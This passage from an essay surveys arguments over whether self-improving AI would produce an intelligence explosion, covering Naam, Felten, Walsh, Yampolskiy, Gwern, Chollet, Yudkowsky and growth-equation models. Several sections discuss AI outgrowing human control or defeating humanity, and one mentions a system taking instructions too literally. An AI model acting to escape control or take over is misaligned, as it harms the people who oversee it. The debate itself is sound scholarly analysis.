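Naam was confident that people could in principle build minds in software or copy them from brains, but he objected to the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which a machine goes from human ability to something godlike within minutes or days by rebuilding itself. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he compared designing a mind to simulating molecules. Exact simulation is infeasible for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods take time that grows as the square of the system's size. Chemists had trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s and still found such problems hard. Naam also mentioned protein folding, though Google DeepMind's AlphaFold later avoided brute-force search by learning from data, as the *Introductory Notes* (2026) to an issue of *Dædalus* recount.

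By analogy, he supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind might grow as the square of its intelligence, meaning its ability to do AI research. He then imagined an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. In his original post, which the independent writer Gwern Branwen quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, this AI could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. In the revised version, the successor is 40% more intelligent than the AI, the next one improves by 19%, and the gains keep shrinking until intelligence has doubled in total.

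Both versions follow from one rule with different starting points. Building a mind of level *x* takes *x*² units of work, and a builder does work in proportion to its own level. Suppose builders at level 1 can build minds of level *s* at most, which takes *s*² units. A builder at level *I* does *I* times as much work, so it can build up to level *s*√*I*.

If *s* is 1, a machine at level 2 can build only a machine at level √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70% of its own level. But on that assumption, people at level 1 could never have built the level-2 machine. Gwern adds that the machine could produce an equally intelligent successor by copying itself.

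If *s* is 2, people can build the level-2 machine, and its descendants reach 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67 on the way to a limit of 4. Naam gave percentages without levels, so this sequence is a reconstruction, but it reproduces his 40%, his 19% and his final doubling from 2 to 4. Other assumptions give very different results under the same rule:

| Level that level-1 builders can reach | Computing power | Successive levels | Long-run result |
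|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2, 1.41, 1.19, 1.09 | Falls toward 1 |
| 2 | Fixed | 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 | Levels off at 4 |
| 10 | Fixed | 1, 10, 31.6, 56.2, 75.0 | Levels off at 100 |
| 2 | Doubles each generation | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Doubles each generation |

With fixed computing power, the ceiling is always *s*², so it depends entirely on how good a machine people can build unaided. Naam had no evidence about that. The ceiling also holds only if nobody ever adds computers. In a second post, Naam presented a reader's graph in which intelligence leveled off in almost every case where difficulty grew faster than intelligence. He noted that the graph left out new hardware arriving over time, but thought it covered hardware the machine designed for itself.

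In the model, each generation also starts its design from scratch. If each could build on the last one's work, going from level *x* to level *x* + 1 would take (*x* + 1)² − *x*², or 2*x* + 1, units. A builder at level *x* works *x* times as fast as one at level 1, so every step would take about equally long. Intelligence would then rise roughly linearly, with no ceiling, even though each step would be a smaller percentage gain than the one before. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) gave the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on as a simple example of gains that shrink forever but whose total passes any limit. Linear growth is not an explosion, however, so this change weakens Naam's claim of a ceiling more than his rejection of a hard takeoff.

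Nothing in complexity theory supports the choice of a square. In chemistry, computing time grows with the square of the system's size, but nobody knows what the corresponding quantities would be for designing a mind. A square is also a mild obstacle, since a trillion times more computing power would let a chemist simulate a system a million times larger.

Naam had better evidence from Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design processors that then helped design the next ones. This loop had far more than one person's intelligence behind it, yet the time to each doubling in performance stayed roughly constant. The example counts against the idea that feedback always produces runaway growth. It is weaker evidence about machines that replace the designers, because Intel's engineers did not get faster as its processors did.

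### Diminishing returns in chess

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, also doubted that feedback would produce an explosion. In January 2018 he began a series of posts with *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, published by Princeton's CITP. He thought machine intelligence was unlikely to grow faster than exponentially, because almost nothing does. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that most measures of human output had grown that way over the long run. Human population growth, for example, had risen from 0.001% a year to 1%. Christiano agreed that growth rates could not rise forever, but thought most people would consider an economy growing much faster than today's to be a singularity.

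Felten's next Princeton CITP post used chess as evidence. For more than thirty years, computers and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially, but the best programs' Elo ratings had risen in nearly a straight line. Under the Elo system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to take 64% of the points. If designing machines is like chess in this way, a machine's rate of improvement would be proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, and its intelligence at time *T* would grow like *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line. Felten could not show that machine design is like chess, but he found it plausible and put the burden of proof on those who shared Good's certainty about an intelligence explosion.

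Some readers answered that a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in quality. Felten replied in Freedom to Tinker's *Archives for January 2018* (2018) that changing the scale can turn a straight line into an exponential, and taking logarithms can turn it back. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it to rank people long before this debate, and because the US federation's skill classes are evenly spaced on it. But Elo ratings don't measure how much a machine speeds up AI research, which is the useful scale for self-improvement. The engineer Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, complained that fears about superintelligence rest on a word with no technical definition, and proposed computational hardness as a firmer basis for judging what AI can do.

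Chess also has a ceiling, because every position has at least one best move and no program can improve on perfect play. Nobody has identified a comparable limit for designing machines. Felten used research by the computer scientist Ken Regan to estimate that perfect chess play would rate about 3600, only one or two hundred points above the best programs of the time.

### Hard for people too

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made a one-paragraph version of the complexity argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He wrote that even exponential improvements cannot overcome computational complexity. Faster computers help least with problems whose difficulty grows faster than exponentially, and no amount of speed will make an undecidable problem decidable. Walsh conceded that much of the theory concerns the worst case, while AI mostly uses heuristics,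 which are rules of thumb that usually work. But he noted that heuristics also have limits, and that even a superhuman intelligence would be unable to solve some problems.

Yampolskiy agreed that machines cannot solve undecidable problems, but argued that a machine does not have to solve them to count as superintelligent, since people cannot solve them either. A machine could fail at every problem on Walsh's list and still be a far better scientist than any human.

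In *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* (Scientific American, 2018), Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, observed that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers. At least for now, he thought, people who could make headway on such problems "need never fear for lack of work." He pointed out that NASA employs far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists than it did human calculators in the 1960s, although computers took over the arithmetic.

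NASA's history shows that cheaper calculation can create work for people while they can still do something the machines cannot. The theorems do not guarantee that people will have such an advantage, because a problem that is hard for computers may be just as hard for brains. As Gwern notes, Go is computationally very difficult, yet programs play it far better than people do. Myhrvold's own example of mathematics is also weaker now, since AI systems settled several famous open problems in 2026.

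In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson called it a "forehead-bangingly common misunderstanding" to think that P ≠ NP stops computers from replacing human mathematicians. He saw no reason why a computer could not simulate a brain, neuron by neuron if necessary, and the simulation would be as good at mathematics as the original. Mathematicians succeed despite the difficulty of finding proofs because evolution and a few thousand years of mathematics have given them useful heuristics, and because they mostly choose questions that connect to things they already understand. Machines would still lack a general method for automating discovery, but they could overtake human mathematicians without one.

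Aaronson was unenthusiastic about the singularity and wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) that there was relatively little worth saying about it yet. But he did not think computational complexity would protect people from intelligent machines. In his 2017 survey, he wrote that robots could defeat humanity without solving arbitrary NP problems quickly, because they would only need to be smarter than people and have better, though still imperfect, heuristics.

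### Gwern's reply, premise by premise

Gwern gave the fullest answer by writing out what the complexity argument has to assume:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are in difficult classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Such tasks are solvable only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
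5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five were true, even very capable machines would change little. Gwern considers each of them questionable or false.

Real tasks are not necessarily as hard as the worst case, so the worst case doesn't show that most tasks are difficult. Programs have found exact solutions to traveling salesman problems with as many as 85,900 cities, although trying every tour would be hopeless with thirty. By 2007, a program had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. People can also make a task easier by changing it. A warehouse robot may be worse than a worker at navigating, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor to guide it. *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*, a retrospective in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how better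 algorithms, machine learning and hardware can now handle many NP-hard problems that once seemed out of reach.

Fast approximation does not work for every problem. Finding a short tour of cities on a map is an easier case because a detour through a third city is never shorter than going straight. If the distances can be any numbers, no fast method can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest unless P = NP. Aaronson points out that many other NP problems are just as hard to approximate, and that cryptographers look for problems that are hard in ordinary cases. He also suspects that people overestimate how often heuristics succeed because nobody attempts the searches that look hopeless.

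The claim that the best agent can have only a slight lead leaves out what theorists call constant factors. Two programs can face the same growth in difficulty while one runs thousands of times faster because of better code or specialized chips. A machine a million times faster can handle a problem a thousand times larger if the work grows as the square of the size, a hundred times larger if it grows as the cube, and only about twenty items larger if each added item doubles the work. Speed is therefore a strong answer to Naam's example of quadratic growth, but it does little against exponential difficulty, where a machine would have to rely on approximation or a better way of stating the problem.

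A machine can also use more computers. Gwern thinks Naam's assumption of fixed resources fits only an AI that can never leave a single computer, and doubts that such an AI could be very intelligent. William Hertling, also a science-fiction writer, made a similar point in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), though he agreed with Naam that there would be no hard takeoff. He imagined a first AI that needs 10,000 computers and wants to test 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea takes ten hours of training and two of testing, and the machine must try them one at a time, one round of improvement takes 1.4 years.

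But Hertling expected hardware to keep getting cheaper. At the pace of Moore's law, the same AI would need only 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. By then there could be a civilization of such machines, or one machine running 10,000 times faster, without any improvement in the AI's design. He thought that would put the future out of human control, which was enough for him to call it a singularity. His timetable depended on Moore's law continuing for two more decades, but companies can also add computing power by spending more.

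Gwern's remaining objections are that a small advantage can bring a large reward in a contest. The 2016 chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, peaked at 2882. The gap implies that Komodo would take about 94% of the points against Carlsen. If no games were drawn, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Gwern also notes that a mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat, but the differences in intelligence don't seem that large. The returns to extra neurons diminish, but humans still gained enough of an advantage to take over the planet.

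These examples are convincing about power, which depends on being better than one's rivals, but less so about self-improvement. A researcher looking for a better design must overcome the difficulty of the problem as well as compete with other researchers, and a slight advantage in skill may bring only a slightly better design. Human brains also took millions of years to evolve, so the comparison with animals gives no reason to expect a fast takeoff.

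Gwern replies that the singularity never required endless acceleration. Good and Vinge needed intelligence only to end up well above the human level, which could happen even if, as Naam had said, his numbers fell short of "escape velocity". Even the reconstructed sequence that stops at 4 ends with a machine four times as capable as the entire team that built the first one.

### Designing a mind as a search problem

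If P equaled NP and NP problems could be solved quickly in practice, self-improvement might be easy. Anyone who could write a quick test for a good design could then find a design that passed it. Aaronson notes that whoever discovered a fast method for solving NP problems could settle the six other Millennium Prize problems by having a computer search for proofs. A machine could similarly search for the shortest program that scores above some level on a set of tests, then use that program to write harder tests. If P ≠ NP, no shortcut always works, and a machine designing its successor would have to rely on heuristics and experiments, as people do.

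Heuristics can still work well on NP-hard problems. One of Aaronson's examples of a problem with an enormous number of possible solutions, each quick to check, is setting the weights of a neural network, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does, so that it classifies a set of test images correctly. Finding the best weights is NP-hard in general, but engineers train networks with billions of weights by changing them a little at a time and accepting a result that is good enough. Complexity theory does not provide an estimate of how much further such methods can go, or of how much more work each improvement will take than the last.

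## Arguments from the deep learning years, 2016 to 2017

In the 2010s deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, greatly improved speech recognition, computer vision and language processing. Most of the gains came from larger networks and more data. Walsh quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the approach, as saying that earlier networks had set no records in speech because "they were not big enough". In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one.

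The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had made the intelligence explosion a public issue. Bostrom argued that machines might go very quickly from human ability to far greater ability, and that people could lose control of them. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate. Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak gave similar warnings.

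Two AI researchers, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), responded with *Rise of Concerns About AI* in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. They observed that most of the warnings came from outside computer science, and wrote that an intelligence explosion runs counter to what the field knows about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. They admitted that nobody had studied the possibility formally, and that a machine redesigning itself might still make significant jumps in ability. They judged the risk of people losing control of machines to be very small and distant, but still wanted colleagues to investigate any way it might happen. They thought nearer problems deserved more effort, including software bugs, cyberattacks and machines that take instructions too literally, such as a self-driving car that drives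 at 125 miles per hour when told to reach the airport as quickly as possible.

### Walsh's case against a runaway

Walsh's argument from computational complexity was one of six in a paper he presented at an AI conference in February 2016. He had no doubt that machines could surpass people, and he predicted that they would within 30 or 40 years (about 2046 to 2056). He wrote that many of his colleagues thought the same. He doubted only that the machines would then improve themselves at a runaway pace. He thought people might have to do much of the programming themselves, painfully, and that the effects on society might be less dramatic than optimists or pessimists expected.

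Walsh defined the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon exceeding human intelligence by orders of magnitude. This definition requires slower growth than Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The function 1/(1 − *t*) grows in that faster way and passes every finite value as *t* approaches 1, while the exponential 2^*t* reaches only 2 at *t* = 1 and remains finite at every later time. If Walsh was right that even exponential growth is unlikely, the faster kind is unlikely too.

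Yampolskiy had published nearly the same list of objections a year before Walsh, so in his 2017 reply he was also answering his own earlier work. He still thought a singularity might not happen, but he leaned toward expecting one.

Some advocates of the singularity had pointed out that silicon is far faster than neurons and keeps getting faster. Walsh replied, adapting a remark by Vinge, that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. In people, at least, intelligence also takes years of experience and training, and a higher clock speed might not shorten that time.

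Yampolskiy objected that nobody has done the experiment. Trainers have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and he thought a dog with thousands of years to practice might learn to play decent chess. He also cited Intel's 286 processor, which is too slow to recognize live speech but could do so if it ran faster. The processor is the better example because it assumes that somebody has already written the speech program, and speed does little for a system that lacks the right program.

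Walsh's dog example therefore shows that faster hardware is not enough, which Chalmers and Kurzweil had already accepted. The example does not apply to a machine that can already do research as well as a person. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) cite Bostrom's suggestion that such a machine might think up to a million times faster than a human, and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. They call Walsh's arguments as a group "far from conclusive".

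Walsh also asked why runaway growth should begin at the human level. Bostrom had written in 2002 that machines would match people only briefly before surpassing them. Intelligence ranges widely, from cockroaches through mice to people. People also vary, so Walsh could not tell whether a machine had to pass the average person or the smartest one who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin had each shown that humanity was less special than it believed, and Walsh expected AI to do the same. He allowed that some other level of intelligence might be a tipping point.

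According to Yampolskiy, the experts who consider the human level special have a mathematical reason, the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a universal computer can. But a cheap laptop with unlimited memory can compute the same things, and nobody expects one to redesign itself. The thesis concerns what a machine can compute, regardless of how long it takes.

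A better reason to single out the human level is that people do the AI research now. Until machines can match them, the supply of researchers grows slowly, because each one takes decades to raise and train. Afterward, anyone with enough computers can add more. The level that matters is therefore that of a good AI researcher, which answers Walsh's question about whose intelligence a machine has to exceed. His argument still has some force, because having more researchers does not guarantee that each improvement makes the next one easier. Yampolskiy had warned in earlier work that the human level might not be enough to start the process. People have long had access to their own source code, DNA, without understanding how it produces their intelligence.

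### Skill at a task and skill at improving

Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that proponents of the singularity confuse being good at a task with being able to get better at it. Chalmers had written that if people produced human-level AI by machine learning, they would probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. Walsh saw no reason to expect this. Learning algorithms often reach a plateau on a task, and no amount of tuning gets them past it. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognizing speech, but this skill had not helped them improve deep learning, and people had worked out every improvement to the algorithms.

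Walsh thought that people, too, find it much easier to learn to do one thing better than to learn to learn better in general. Average performance on IQ tests rose during the twentieth century, but slowly, and raising one's own IQ was as hard in 2016 as it had been a hundred years earlier. He also claimed in the original paper that people use only a fraction of their brains' capabilities, but he dropped that sentence from the version he published in 2017.

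Yampolskiy replied, much as Good had reasoned, that a machine better than people at everything could also improve its successors, if improvement was still possible. He considered that condition unproven, so he called the objection probably the strongest of the six.

Walsh's evidence only weakly supports his conclusion. A speech recognizer does no engineering, so its failure to improve deep learning reveals little about a machine that does engineering well. People are also a poor comparison, because they cannot copy themselves or edit their own neurons. Yampolskiy lists copying and editing among the advantages of software.

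But Walsh was right that the argument for an explosion needs another assumption. Chalmers had stated it openly as the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next machine. If the thesis is false, every machine may improve on the last while the total improvement stays small. Neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy had measurements that could show whether it is true.

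### Gains that shrink

Progress on an AI problem is often easy at first and hard later. Walsh thought this helped explain why the first AI researchers had been so optimistic. He cited Allen and Greaves's complexity brake as a second source of diminishing returns.

His example uses the same halving gains that show why Good's conclusion does not follow. A machine that starts at level 1 and first gains one half reaches 1.5, then 1.75, 1.875 and 1.9375. Each gain covers only half the distance left to 2, so the machine never doubles its original intelligence.

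The result depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink. If the first gain is *g* and each later gain is a fraction *r* of the one before, the gains add up to *g*/(1 − *r*). With a first gain of one half, the total is 1 when *r* is 0.5 and 5 when *r* is 0.9. Yampolskiy replied with the harmonic series, whose terms shrink but whose sum has no limit. The table compares these cases with two in which the gains do not shrink. Every machine in it starts at level 1 and gains one half in the first generation.

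| Later gains | Level after 10 generations | Level after 100 generations | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the previous gain | 2.00 | 2.00 | Stays below 2 |
| 90% of the previous gain | 4.26 | 6.00 | Stays below 6 |
| 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on | 3.02 | 5.20 | No limit, ever slower |
| Always 1/2 | 6 | 51 | Straight line |
| Half the current level | 57.7 | About 400 quadrillion | Exponential |

The machine with a ceiling of 6 stays ahead of Yampolskiy's machine, which has no ceiling, for more than 200 generations. Someone watching only the first hundred could easily conclude that the machine with the ceiling was the unlimited one. Shrinking gains and impressive starts are therefore both weak evidence about whether a machine has a ceiling and how low it is.

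Yampolskiy's series has no ceiling, but it doesn't produce an explosion by itself. His machine would need more than 12,000 generations to reach ten times its starting level. That would take over a thousand years at one generation a month, or about seventeen months at one an hour. He also suggested that a machine's discoveries might become more valuable as the machine improved, so that returns would not diminish. Walsh had written only that the overall change in intelligence "could be bounded", and his example shows that it could.

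### Physical limits and other limits

Walsh noted that physics limits any thinking machine. Nothing travels faster than light, and nobody can know exactly where a particle is and exactly how fast it is moving at the same time. He added that complex systems sometimes have limits too. For example, the relation between brain size and group size in primates suggests that a person can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit. He saw no reason to think that people are near that limit, but also little reason to think that it must be far above human intelligence.

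This is the only argument here that shows something to be impossible, namely that a machine with finite space and energy could become infinitely intelligent. Yampolskiy replied, as Chalmers and Hutter had, that the limits may be too far away to matter. Nerve signals travel at around 100 meters a second at best, and light travels about three million times as fast, so the speed of light by itself would allow signals in a machine to travel much faster than those in the brain.

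Yampolskiy himself had pointed out a nearer limit, which is that performance at some tasks can't improve past a certain point, as with chess ratings. In 2007 computer scientists found a way to play checkers perfectly, which left no room for improvement. Some of the tasks involved in building AI may have a similar limit, but that matters only if the machine can't make further progress by improving at another task.

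### The debate in the ACM's magazine

*Communications of the ACM* returned to the subject in February 2017 with two skeptical essays. In *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Alan Bundy (2017), an AI researcher in Edinburgh, called the singularity ill conceived because it treats intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, that AI is gradually climbing. He saw intelligence as a space with many dimensions, with AI moving through it in many directions at once. He gave four examples of systems that were excellent at one thing and could do nothing else: the chess computer Deep Blue, the self-driving car Tartan Racing, the quiz-playing system Watson and AlphaGo. Deep Blue and AlphaGo even needed a person to move the pieces.

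Bundy thought general machine intelligence was possible, since he believed science could eventually explain all of human thought. But he had lived through too many waves of enthusiasm to expect the latest one to succeed. He expected a "zoo" of specialized machines, each as intelligent as its task required. He was more worried about people trusting stupid machines with too much. In the 1980s he had joined other computer scientists in opposing the US Strategic Defense Initiative, which was meant to shoot down Soviet missiles within seconds, leaving no time for a human decision. Early-warning systems had already mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack.

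In the other essay, Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) repeated the objection that Moore's law describes only hardware, and added that AI had not progressed exponentially in any meaningful sense. It had advanced in irregular spurts, and almost all recent successes were on narrow tasks for which engineers had large collections of labeled examples. In their view, the argument that superintelligence is dangerous rested mostly on logical possibility. They thought a singularity was extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future and considered job losses the more urgent problem.

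Readers wrote in to disagree. Smith, in *Address the Consequences of AI in Advance*, accepted that raw computing power does not bring intelligence, but thought that computer science might be one conceptual breakthrough away from general AI. In Smith's view, the computing power, sensors and algorithms already existed and would quickly come into use once somebody found the right architecture, though nobody could know whether that would take a day or ten years. In an exchange of letters with Bundy, Myriam Abramson objected that four programs designed to be narrow could not show that smart machines were harmless. She mentioned a DeepMind program that learned to play games from the screen and made its own moves. Bundy answered that she was extrapolating from spectacular success in one narrow area to success in general, the mistake he had warned about.

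Bundy described the systems of 2017 accurately, but large language models later handled translation, programming and conversation in a single system. His point about many dimensions is also a weaker objection to the intelligence explosion than he supposed, because a machine that excelled only at designing AI could still start Good's loop. The objection would hold if designing AI required most other human abilities, and Bundy did say that general AI would need common sense, which computers lacked. Dubhashi and Lappin, like Allen and Greaves, described progress in irregular spurts, but Smith recognized that such spurts are as compatible with an early singularity as with a late one. A later opinion piece in the same magazine, *Three AI Futures*, warned that the way companies develop AI may be helping the world drift toward an unwanted singularity.

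### Chollet on brains and their surroundings

In November 2017, François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, published the most widely discussed attack on the intelligence explosion. Early replies give its title as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but Chollet's website lists it as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", which fits his arguments better. He later said in an AI Podcast interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, that his case was "not like a mathematical proof of anything" and that he only wanted to question a dominant story.

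Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes Chollet's claim that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". In Chollet's view, an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human. He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems.

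A coin toss illustrates the theorem. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, a thousand heads followed by a tail is exactly as likely as a thousand heads followed by another head, so no way of predicting the next toss can beat guessing. But the real world has patterns, which some methods can learn. Yudkowsky's example was Laplace's rule of succession, which after *M* heads and *N* tails puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After four heads and no tails, that is five sixths. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it is about two thirds. The rule can learn any bias the coin may have, which makes it more general than a rule that always puts the probability of heads at 73 percent. People are more general still, because they also notice when heads and tails alternate.

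This reply is decisive against the theorem, which Aaronson also dismissed as a trivial statement about random problems. A machine only needs to be good at the problems this universe presents, not at every conceivable problem. Chollet's website now lists general intelligence among the things he is trying to develop, so his denial makes most sense as a rejection of absolute generality.

As further evidence, he wrote that a human brain put into an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence. He thought that a superhuman brain in a human body would do no better than a clever person. He argued that if brains mattered most, people with extremely high IQs would be solving problems that everyone else thought unsolvable.

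In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky accepted that every mind needs some experience but denied that it must need a lot. He relied heavily on the example of AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. He also thought that differences among people reveal little about what is possible, because all human brains have nearly the same design. He compared humans with chimpanzees instead, noting that people have walked on the Moon while even the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets.

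AlphaGo Zero shows that, in at least one field, a machine can quickly outdo what human culture took centuries to learn. It is weaker evidence that a machine could do the same in science. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a computer can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. Chemists have to wait for reactions, and nobody can score a new theory as reliably as a game of Go.

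Chollet also argued that no single human could build an AI, because doing so takes a civilization with its books, tools and accumulated knowledge. He concluded that no single AI could build a better one either. Yudkowsky answered by citing a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. The match shows how badly a group can combine its abilities, but choosing a chess move is harder to divide among people than research is.

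Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, gave a better answer in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains how much influence a person has, and gave the sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis as an example. But he pointed out that a simulated population of average people, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up scientific discovery. Barak thus accepted Chollet's claim that progress comes from civilizations, and supposed that computers could run something like a civilization, starting with all the books people have already written.

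### Bottlenecks and the pace of science

Chollet's remaining argument was that self-improving systems are common and none of them explodes, because something else always becomes the bottleneck. He wrote that better robots build better robots, empires use their armies to conquer more land, and money earns more money. On the AI Podcast he described a device that measures its own acceleration and uses its engine to add more in proportion. It never reaches infinite speed, because air resistance increases until it can go no faster, and without air some other limit would apply.

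Yudkowsky replied for MIRI that some feedback loops, such as a nuclear explosion, are much faster than others. He imagined researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster but who had only ordinary computers and could do no new physical experiments. He guessed that AI might then advance about 50 times faster. In effect, he conceded that bottlenecks could cancel 95 percent of the speedup, but the researchers would still make 50 years of progress in one year.

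Luuk (2026) used a computer simulation to make the bottleneck argument more exact in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. An agent searched for improvements by testing one hypothesis at a time. A more intelligent agent chose better hypotheses, but each test took just as long. Even an agent that always made the best available choice needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in the physical world, compared with 9.4 when each test was a hundred times faster. Luuk assumed that intelligence cannot shorten a test, so the simulation does not show that experiments impose a minimum time. Real scientists can run tests in parallel, or design one that settles several questions. Luuk also makes an exception for purely digital work. Much AI research consists of running programs, although the largest training runs take months.

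Chollet's main example of a self-improving system was science, which he considered the best available model for a self-improving AI. Science produces computers and the internet, which help scientists do more science. Yet he had argued in a 2012 essay that scientific progress was linear even though the resources going into it grew exponentially. He wrote that physics did about as well between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half century, and that mathematics was advancing no faster than in 1920. On the podcast he cited work by the writer and physicist Michael Nielsen, who had asked experts to judge the significance of discoveries from different periods. As Chollet described the results, the yearly amount of significant discovery was flat in every field.

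He attributed this to what he called exponential friction. The first people to enter a field make the easy discoveries. Their successors have more to learn before they can contribute, more colleagues to keep up with and more expensive experiments to run. Counts of papers and patents rise exponentially, but he thought they mostly measure how many people work in science.

Barak argued that science has instead been accelerating, because scientists use its results to make further progress. For example, quantum physics led to better computers, which scientists then used to simulate physics. Yudkowsky broadly accepted that recent science had been linear, but blamed human bureaucracy and the need to educate every new person from scratch, whereas a machine could copy its knowledge. He objected more strongly to Chollet's general claim that no complex system in the real world keeps growing exponentially,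 because the world economy has done roughly that for a long time.

The world economy refutes the general claim, but not the narrower one about science. The weakness of the narrower claim is how it measures progress. Experts may underrate recent discoveries whose uses are not yet known, and progress that looks linear by one measure can look exponential by another, as Felten's dispute over chess ratings showed.

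Even if Chollet is right about science, the consequences depend on why research effort has grown at the rate it has. Suppose that each step forward takes twice as much research as the one before, and that the number of researchers doubles every twenty years. Science advances by one step every twenty years, which is linear progress from exponential effort. If machines did the research and their number doubled every year, science would advance by one step a year, which is still linear but twenty times faster. Progress would become runaway only if each step also made the research workforce grow faster than the problems became harder.

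## Growth equations for self-improving AI, 2020 to 2026

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how quickly problems become harder by comparing US productivity growth with the amount of research behind it. They found that research productivity, the growth that a given amount of research brings, halves about every 13 years. By the time they wrote, keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

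These figures support the skeptics, but falling research productivity does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion. An eighteenfold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over the same four decades or so, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. Returns are much lower across the whole economy, where productivity growing by 1.5 percent a year takes about 47 years to double, and research effort has to double more than three times in that period. If machines did the research and every improvement enlarged their workforce in proportion, progress could keep accelerating with returns like those for chips, but would slow down with returns like those for the whole economy.

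The philosopher David Thorstad used the evidence on research productivity in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders had not supplied the strong evidence it needs. He pointed to the rising difficulty of finding ideas, bottlenecks, physical limits, and fields such as chess, where exponentially more computing power has brought only steady gains. Bostrom had written in 2014 that a machine's rate of improvement equals the "optimization power" applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. But nobody had measured either quantity, and Thorstad thought Bostrom had given little reason to expect recalcitrance to stay low. Thorstad's argument is a fair answer to anyone who, like Good, considers an intelligence explosion unquestionable, but it doesn't establish what a measurement of AI research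 itself would show.

### Three kinds of growth from one equation

Most attempts at such a measurement start from a simple growth equation. If *A* is the capability of AI systems, it grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *k* sets the overall pace, and the returns exponent *r* measures how strongly current capability speeds up further progress. The table shows how *A* grows when it starts at 1 and *k* is 1.

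| Returns exponent *r* | *A* at time 1 | *A* at time 1.9 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | Keeps rising, but by ever smaller percentages |
| 1 | 2.72 | 6.7 | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | Vertical asymptote at time 2 |

At time 1, the highest value is less than twice the lowest. At time 1.9, the curve with the exponent of 1.5 is sixty times as high as the exponential, and it grows without limit as time approaches 2.

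The time each doubling takes explains the difference. With an exponent of 1, every doubling takes equally long. With 0.5, each takes 41 percent longer than the one before. With 1.5, each takes 29 percent less time, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, corresponds to an exponent of 2. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had proposed much the same model in 1985, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

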